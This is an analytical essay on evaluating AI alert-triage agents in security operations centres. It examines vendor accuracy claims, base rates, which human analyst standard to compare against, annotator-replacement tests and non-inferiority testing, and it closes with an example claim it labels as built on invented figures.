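Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30–50%. That is plausible for A3, but A2 might have saved almost nothing or half, depending on which end of A2's manual estimate is right. If A5 saved 10 minutes per ticket, those tickets would have taken about 31 minutes by hand, longer than A5's estimate for complex work. The comparison may understate the saving because the recorded times include interruptions, unlike the manual estimates, but people also often misremember how long routine work takes.

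The earlier paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou measured the time saved directly, though only on eight tickets and with the agent's builders as the analysts. They did each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated the order. The agent saved 36% of the time overall. It saved 56% on the four tickets they did by hand first, but only 4% on the four they did with the agent first, because they already knew the answer when they did the work by hand. Counting only the first attempt at each ticket avoids this problem and gives 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, a saving of 37%, though the two times come from different tickets.

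The time savings that vendors report depend heavily on how long they assume manual triage takes. CrowdStrike (2025) says its triage agent, Charlotte AI, saves more than 40 hours of work a week on average, based on five minutes of manual work per alert. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026), by CrowdStrike's own researchers, puts this time at around an hour.

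### UnderDefense's 99.3%

Vendors report much higher agreement than the university SOC had. UnderDefense's *AI SOC in 500 Real Incidents* (2026) describes a two-week test in which a customer sent the company 12,000 investigations. The customer's analysts did their normal work in parallel, and the agent's verdicts matched theirs 99.3% of the time.

The design has strengths. The alerts came from the customer's own queue, and the customer's own staff labeled them. UnderDefense's *AI SOC in Practice* (2026) says the system was "behind a black box", which suggests that the analysts didn't see its answers, though neither article says so outright.

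But UnderDefense doesn't say how many of the alerts were malicious or how often the two sides agreed on those. An agreement rate of 99.3% leaves 84 disagreements. Suppose both sides flagged the same number of alerts:

| Share flagged by each side | Alerts flagged by each | Flagged by both | Agreement on flagged alerts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 558 | 93% | 0.93 |
| 1% | 120 | 78 | 65% | 0.65 |
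| 0.5% | 60 | 18 | 30% | 0.30 |

The first row fits UnderDefense's statement that it passes about 5% of investigations to a person. Confirmed attacks would presumably be rarer. In the same article, UnderDefense warns that percentages mislead when attacks are rare and advises buyers to look for vendors that report how many real threats they catch, but it doesn't report that number for this test.

The quality of the human labels is also unknown. A team of 20 analysts working full time for two weeks, doing nothing else, would have had eight minutes for each of 12,000 investigations. Two parties that both quickly close obvious false alarms can agree on nearly everything without exercising much judgement, so the result may not show the "parity on judgment" that UnderDefense claims.

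### Intezer's 98%

Intezer advertises 98% verdict accuracy for its agent and says that fewer than 2% of alerts go to a person. The Hacker News, a security news site, links the 98% figure to 25 million alerts from Intezer's customers.

Figures in *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026) suggest that a little over 1% of those alerts were malicious. A typical organisation has about 450,000 alerts a year, and roughly 50 real threats start as low-severity alerts. Those 50 are nearly 1% of all confirmed incidents, so there must be somewhat more than 5,000 incidents in total. At that rate, an agent that closed every alert would be right almost 99% of the time, slightly more often than Intezer's agent.

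The 98% is therefore hard to interpret without separate results for malicious alerts, but Intezer has published such results for an earlier year. Tevet (2025), in *3 Critical Metrics for Evaluating AI SOC Solutions*, reports that in 2024 the agent was right on 97.7% of false positives and 93.45% of real threats. It therefore missed about one threat in 15, far fewer than if it had closed every alert.

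The labels come mainly from Intezer. Tevet (2025) reports in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* that the company's analysts review a random 5% of alerts, and that customers can mark a verdict with a thumbs up or down. The random sample is a good idea because it includes alerts that nobody complained about. But customers can rate a verdict only after seeing it, and Tevet doesn't say whether the company's reviewers reach their own verdict before looking at the agent's.

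Tevet gives a margin of error below two percentage points, which probably applies to the overall score. A sample of 2,400 alerts is enough for such a margin, but if 4% of them were malicious, the score on real threats would be based on 96 cases and have a margin of about five points.

### CrowdStrike's 98%

CrowdStrike claims "over 98% accuracy" for Charlotte AI and, in a footnote, defines accuracy as matching the decisions of Falcon Complete, its managed security team. The agent also learned from millions of that team's past decisions. A high score therefore shows that it has learned to decide as the team does, including any mistakes the team makes regularly.

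CrowdStrike (2025) later extended the claim from alerts on computers to alerts about user accounts and cloud services. It also says that Falcon Complete's analysts review the agent's output in their daily work. If the decisions used for scoring come from that work, the analysts were not blind to the agent's answers. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether they were blind, and it doesn't publish what share of the alerts were malicious or how often the agent and the analysts agreed on those.

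The article also calls triage one of the most inconsistent activities in security operations, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% agreement. If two analysts each agree with the agent on 98% of the same alerts, they must agree with each other on at least 96%, because they can differ only where at least one of them disagrees with the agent. Either these analysts were very consistent, the agent's answers had influenced them, or nearly all the alerts were easy.

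Khanna and colleagues give much more detail in their research, though their model isn't necessarily the one in the product. They trained it on Windows alerts that analysts at a security company's SOC had labelled, then tested it on 42,686 alerts from a later week. It matched the human label on 82.6% of them.

One likely reason for the lower score is the mix of alerts. The results for a sample of 1,000 test alerts imply that about 61% were malicious. On that sample, Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model without special training for the task, recognised 97.2% of benign alerts but only 47.0% of malicious ones, and so matched the human labels 66.6% of the time. If 2% of the alerts had been malicious, the same model would have scored

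0.98 × 97.2% + 0.02 × 47.0% ≈ 96.2%

while still missing more than half of the threats.

Khanna and colleagues also tested which alerts their system could close automatically. They set a confidence threshold at which 98% of the alerts it closed were benign, according to the analysts' labels. In the later test week, the benign share fell to 90.8%. If 61% of all the test alerts were malicious, the system would have closed about 1,100 alerts that analysts had labelled malicious. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* presents the test results under the 98% target and doesn't mention the drop.

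The three vendors' headline figures compare as follows:

| | UnderDefense | Intezer | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 99.3% agreement | 98% verdict accuracy | Over 98% accuracy |
| Who set the labels | The customer's analysts | Apparently Intezer's analysts, plus customers' feedback | CrowdStrike's managed security team |
| Share of malicious alerts | Not given | A little over 1%, by inference | Not given |
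| Were analysts blind to the agent's answer? | Apparently | Customers were not; unclear for reviewers | Unclear; they see its answers in daily work |
| Agreement on malicious alerts | Not given | 93.45% in 2024 | Not given |

Some vendors' figures don't measure agreement. Rapid7 (2025) reports a "99.93% benign alert closure rate", which could mean that the system closes 99.93% of benign alerts or that 99.93% of the alerts it closes are benign. If it means the former, the figure gives no information about missed attacks.

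### The case for testing against the customer's own team

A vendor could reasonably reply that a SOC wants its alerts handled according to its own policy, not an abstract judgment about who is an attacker, and that its analysts' decisions are the best available record of that policy. Unlike any public benchmark, a blind comparison on thousands of the customer's own alerts can test whether an agent knows that tunnels are ordinary at this university or that the Eindhoven SOC doesn't escalate failed attacks.

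This argument works best for UnderDefense's test. If the analysts were blind, the customer learned that the agent would have changed the verdict on only 84 of 12,000 investigations. For a SOC that is satisfied with its team, this is useful evidence that it could hand over routine work without much disruption. The argument is weaker for CrowdStrike, whose figure measures how well the agent's decisions match the policy of CrowdStrike's own managed service. Customers of that service would get those decisions anyway, but an organisation with unusual software or a different tolerance for risk might not want them.

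Fit to policy is also easier to measure than accuracy, because a customer doesn't need to know which alerts were real attacks. But even at an hour each, senior analysts could re-examine all 84 disagreements in about two working weeks of one person's time, and find out whether the agent had caught attacks that the team missed or missed ones that the team caught. To measure accuracy, they would also need to recheck a random sample of the alerts that both the agent and the team had closed, using evidence that neither had seen.

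## What an agent must match when analysts disagree

When a SOC's analysts disagree about an alert, an agent can't match all of them, so a claim of human-level triage needs a rule for which human answer counts. The agent could be compared with at least five standards: the average analyst, the best analyst, a panel's joint verdict, the normal range of disagreement between analysts, or the truth about each alert, which isn't a human standard.

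The same agent can pass by some of these and fail by others, as the published verdicts from the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues show. Of the 12 analysts, four judged all six cases correctly, five got five right, two got four and one got three, so the average is exactly five. Suppose two agents also get five right each. Agent A's one mistake is to dismiss a blocked attempt by a machine to contact an attacker's control server (Case 3). Agent B's is to raise the alarm over the organisation's own vulnerability scanner (Case 1).

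| Standard | Human figure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average analyst | 5 of 6 | Level | Level |
| Best analyst | 6 of 6 | Behind | Behind |
| Majority of the 12 analysts | 6 of 6 | Behind | Behind |
| Agreement with the analysts | 78% | 78%, level | 70%, behind |
| Real attacks caught | None needed | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Agent A's verdicts are closer to the analysts', but Agent B catches more attacks.

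### The average analyst and the best analyst

The average is a natural standard because a SOC gives most alerts to whoever is on shift, so average performance is roughly what it gets without the agent. But a few poor scores can lower the average enough for an agent to pass easily. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives the example of a model that scores 70 on an exam while three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people. In the SOC exercise, leaving out the analyst who scored three raises the average to 5.2, and both agents score just below that.

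Matching the best analyst is a more demanding standard, and arguably what "expert-level" ought to mean. But the top score in a group is partly luck. If all 12 analysts had the same five-in-six chance of being right on each of the six cases, each would get a perfect score with probability (5/6)⁶, or 33%, so about four of them would do so, and four did. The overall spread of scores is also about what chance would produce, so the exercise gives no real evidence that the four perfect scorers are better at verdicts than their colleagues.

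Which analyst ranks best also depends on the measure. The four analysts who got every verdict right gave only one or two correct explanations each. Another analyst got five verdicts right and gave four correct explanations, the most of anyone. That analyst's only wrong verdict was on Case 4, the Windows connectivity check with the disputed answer. If the paper's footnote is right and the alarm was real, this analyst would be the only one with every verdict right.

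In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to justify their figure for human performance if it is neither the average nor the same measure they use for the model. Under this standard, a vendor that compared its agent's average score with the bottom quarter of analysts would have to explain why.

### A panel's verdict

Several analysts together are usually more accurate than one. If three analysts are each right 83% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

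0.83³ + 3 × 0.83² × 0.17 = 0.572 + 0.351 ≈ 92%

Real errors tend to cluster on hard alerts, which reduces this gain. Suppose each analyst is right 95% of the time on the easiest 80% of alerts and 35% of the time on the rest, or 83% overall. A majority vote of three raises accuracy to 99% on the easy alerts, where analysts are usually right, but lowers it to 28% on the hard ones, where they are usually wrong. Overall accuracy is then 85%. Errors were less clustered in the exercise. With the success rates observed on its six cases, a majority vote of three new analysts would be right about 91% of the time.

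By the paper's main answer key, the majority of all 12 analysts was right on every case. If the footnote is right, the majority was wrong about Case 4 and scores five, the same as the analysts in the middle of the group.

The main objection to this standard is practical. Few SOCs could put three people on every alert, so an agent that falls short of a panel may still be better than anyone available on a night shift. A panel seems more useful for deciding the correct answers in a test than for setting the score an agent must reach.

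### Staying within the range of human disagreement

Another approach is to ask whether the agent disagrees with analysts more than they disagree with each other. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and it suits questions that depend on judgement or local policy. It would also provide a baseline for vendors' agreement figures, such as CrowdStrike's 98%.

In the exercise, two analysts picked at random gave the same verdict about 78% of the time. Agent A also matches 78% of the analysts' verdicts (54 of 69), partly because three analysts made the same mistake it did on Case 3. Agent B matches only 70% (48 of 69), because no analyst agreed with it that the scanner was an attack. An agent that got every case right would match 87% (60 of 69).

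Agents therefore score lower under this standard for unusual mistakes than for common ones. That may be reasonable if unusual mistakes make an agent hard to work with, but here the agent that dismissed a real attack scores higher. An agent would also score lower for recognising an attack that every analyst missed.

### The alternative annotator test

A simple comparison of averages doesn't show whether an agent could take the place of a particular analyst. A held-out comparison does this by scoring the agent and one analyst against the remaining analysts, then repeating the process for each analyst in turn. Calderon and colleagues turned this into a formal procedure, the alternative annotator test:

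1. At least three people judge the same random sample of cases.
2. Researchers set one person aside. For each case, they find the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer as the agent, and the share who gave the same answer as the held-out person. The larger share wins the case, and equal shares are a tie.
3. They calculate the share of cases on which the agent wins or ties, and the same share for the held-out person.
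4. They test whether the agent's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. They repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The agent passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

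Agent A and one of the four analysts with perfect scores differ only on Case 3, where eight of the other 11 analysts agree with the held-out analyst. The agent therefore wins or ties on five of six cases, and the analyst does so on all six. Across all 12 analysts, before any allowance, Agent A is ahead of two, level with four and behind six.

Agent B gets the same result, because the method counts who wins each case, not by how much. Two of the six analysts ahead of the agents skipped some cases, and the method leaves skipped cases out. One of them scored only four out of six but answered only four cases, all correctly.

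Six cases are far too few for the significance test in step 4. Calderon and colleagues set a minimum of 30 and find that 50 to 100 are usually enough. They also assume that no trustworthy answer key exists and that the group's judgement is the best substitute. Under these assumptions, they prove that the ideal model always gives the majority answer, even when the majority is wrong.

The test has a serious weakness when one answer dominates, which Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts are attacks and every analyst recognises all 20. An agent that closes every alert ties with each analyst on 980 and loses on 20, so its share of wins and ties is 0.98, against 1 for each analyst. The agent passes because the gap of 0.02 is well within all the suggested allowances.

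To correct this, they weight each case by the inverse of how common its majority answer is. The 20 attacks then count as much as the 980 harmless alerts, the agent's share drops to 0.5, and the agent fails. But the weighting makes the results much less precise. By their formula, these 1,000 alerts carry about as much information as 78 equally weighted ones, and a sample of 100 alerts with two attacks carries as much as eight. The advice to use 50 to 100 cases therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary SOC queue.

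Calderon and colleagues also warn that researchers could help a model pass by choosing weak people to compare it with. They recommend always reporting how well the people agreed with each other. When only one expert is available, they suggest testing whether the model or less experienced people come closer to the expert's answers. That test would fit the Eindhoven SOC, where a tier-two analyst's labels served as the standard for tier-one interns.

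In most SOCs, different people handle different alerts, so no group of analysts has judged them all. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to this situation. The test repeatedly draws three human answers per case, replaces one at random with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the data show that disagreement, measured as 1 − α, grows by no more than 10%. If the human analysts' alpha were 0.51, as in the SOC exercise, alpha with the model's answers included would have to stay above about 0.46.

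This version handles rare attacks better. If three analysts agree perfectly on the same 1,000 alerts, replacing one of them with the agent that closes everything cuts alpha from 1 to about 0.49, so the agent clearly fails.

Omar and colleagues tried the test on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, none of them security alerts. With default instructions, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. On the one dataset with independent answers, eight of the nine setups at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, since a model that answers at random can start to pass when alpha is below 0.1. They also point out that shared bias between people and models is a problem for every test of this kind.

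### Known outcomes and costs

If researchers know which alerts were attacks, they can measure how many the agent misses and how much unnecessary work it creates, without asking what a person would have said. These are the results a SOC ultimately cares about, and overall accuracy can hide them. Suppose two raters each judge 1,000 alerts, including 20 attacks:

| | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Accuracy | Share of attacks missed |
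|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 38 | 96% | 10% |
| Rater 2 | 12 | 28 | 96% | 60% |

Rater 2 raises ten fewer false alarms but misses ten more attacks. If each false alarm takes 20 minutes of a senior analyst's time, Rater 2 saves the SOC a little over three hours.

The same thing happened on a small scale in the exercise. Of the five analysts who scored five, three dismissed a real attack and one left a real attack unanswered. Only the fifth made a mistake about an alarm marked false in the answer key.

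Ground truth is a better standard than analysts' opinions, but it isn't available for most live alerts. Calculating the cost of errors also means guessing how much harm a missed attack would do. A SOC deciding whether to hand work to an agent still needs to know how well its analysts perform, because an agent that misses 10% of attacks is better than analysts who miss 30% but worse than analysts who miss 5%.

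### What "matches a tier-one analyst" leaves open

Even with a standard chosen, a claim that an agent "matches a tier-one analyst" is too vague to test, partly because the analysts are unspecified and tier labels vary between SOCs. Microsoft (2024) adds another meaning by sorting the professionals in its Copilot trial by years of experience, with up to two years at level one and three or four at level two. None of the analysts in the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues had more than three years in a SOC, which would put them at level one or two. If all their IT experience counted, most would be at the top level. Claims about tier two have the same problem. Begimher and colleagues give a detection range of 85–90% for tier-two analysts without describing who those analysts were.

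*Agentic Observability (2026)* shows how much an agent's lead can depend on which people it is compared with, although it studied faults in Adobe's online shopping systems, not attacks. On one measure, the agent scored 88.4%, six points above specialist engineers (82.4%) and 33 above general support analysts (55.6%). Support analysts at Adobe make only a first diagnosis and escalate when necessary, so they are the closer equivalent of tier one. Beating them is weak evidence that an agent could replace the engineers.

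The mix of alerts matters too. On a queue of mostly harmless alerts, an agent could match both groups of Eindhoven interns and still be much worse at recognising attacks than the group that followed the 13-step process.

What an agent must match also depends on what it has to produce. The average analyst in the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues gave five correct verdicts but about two correct explanations. An agent with three correct explanations would beat ten of the 12 analysts, yet half of its explanations would be missing or wrong. If a SOC needs reasons that a colleague can act on, matching its analysts may not be good enough. The actions an agent recommends need a separate comparison.

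Claims about speed can also be confusing. Microsoft wrote in 2026 that its phishing agent "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone". The number matches the main result of Bono's trial, but that result measured malicious emails found *per minute* by analysts using the agent. Unaided analysts in the trial caught 79% of the malicious emails, so even a perfect agent could have found only about 1.3 times as many. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports that Google disclosed how much analysis time its agent saves but not its false-positive rate.

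Finally, the claim should include separate rates for the two kinds of error. A single figure such as Rapid7's 99.93% is not enough. Suppose a queue of 10,000 alerts contains ten attacks, and an agent escalates three of the attacks and closes everything else. It is right about 99.93% of the alerts it closed but has missed 70% of the attacks.

### Finding no gap and showing equivalence

To show that an agent is as good as analysts, a study must rule out a shortfall larger than the stated margin. A finding of "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small study can miss a real gap.

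Suppose analysts are right 85% of the time, an agent is right 84% of the time, and the margin is five percentage points. The table treats every judgement as independent, which makes the intervals narrower than they would be in practice:

| Judgements on each side | 90% interval for agent minus analysts | Significant difference? | Shown to be within five points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −7.0 to +5.0 points | No | No |
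| 2,000 | −2.9 to +0.9 points | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | −1.6 to −0.4 points | Yes | Yes |

The smallest study finds no difference but doesn't rule out that the agent is seven points worse. The largest study shows that the agent is worse, but by less than the margin chosen for a difference that matters.

A non-inferiority test aims to rule out a large shortfall, and an equivalence test aims to rule out a large difference in either direction. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) used an equivalence test to see whether a language model could replace each person in a group without noticeably changing the group's alpha. In this kind of test, a small p-value supports equivalence. The results supported equivalence for a set of film ratings (p = 0.004) but not for a set of political fact-checks (p = 0.155). The fact-check data therefore didn't establish that the model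 behaves the same as people, but they don't prove that it behaves differently either.

He and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could pass as human, so an equivalence test makes sense for their study. A non-inferiority test is usually the better choice for a SOC, because it would be odd to reject an agent for giving more consistent verdicts or catching more attacks than analysts do.

When attacks are rare, an agent that closes every alert would fall within a margin set on overall accuracy, so a SOC should set separate margins for missed attacks and false alarms.

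### A claim that could be checked

The following example uses invented figures. It is limited to triage at a single SOC and takes the average analyst as its standard, but says enough for someone else to repeat the test and find the claim false:

In March 2027, version 3.1 of the agent and 12 analysts at one hospital group's SOC judged the same 900 alerts. The analysts had six months to two years of triage experience there. An outside team had caused 300 of the alerts with planted attacks. The other 600 were a random sample from the SOC's queue, and two senior analysts had confirmed that they were harmless using evidence from the following month. Four analysts judged each alert separately. They and the agent had the same logs and asset list, up to 15 minutes per alert, and no access to each other's answers. The analysts did not use AI. The only choices were to close or escalate, and running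 out of time counted as an error. The agent missed 10% of the attacks and the average analyst missed 12%. The agent escalated 6% of the harmless alerts and the average analyst 5%. Before the test, we set a margin of five percentage points for how much worse the agent could be than the average analyst on each rate. The one-sided 95% confidence limits, which account for variation among analysts and among alerts, were within that margin for both rates. We did not test explanations or recommended actions. Every verdict is available for rechecking, with names removed.
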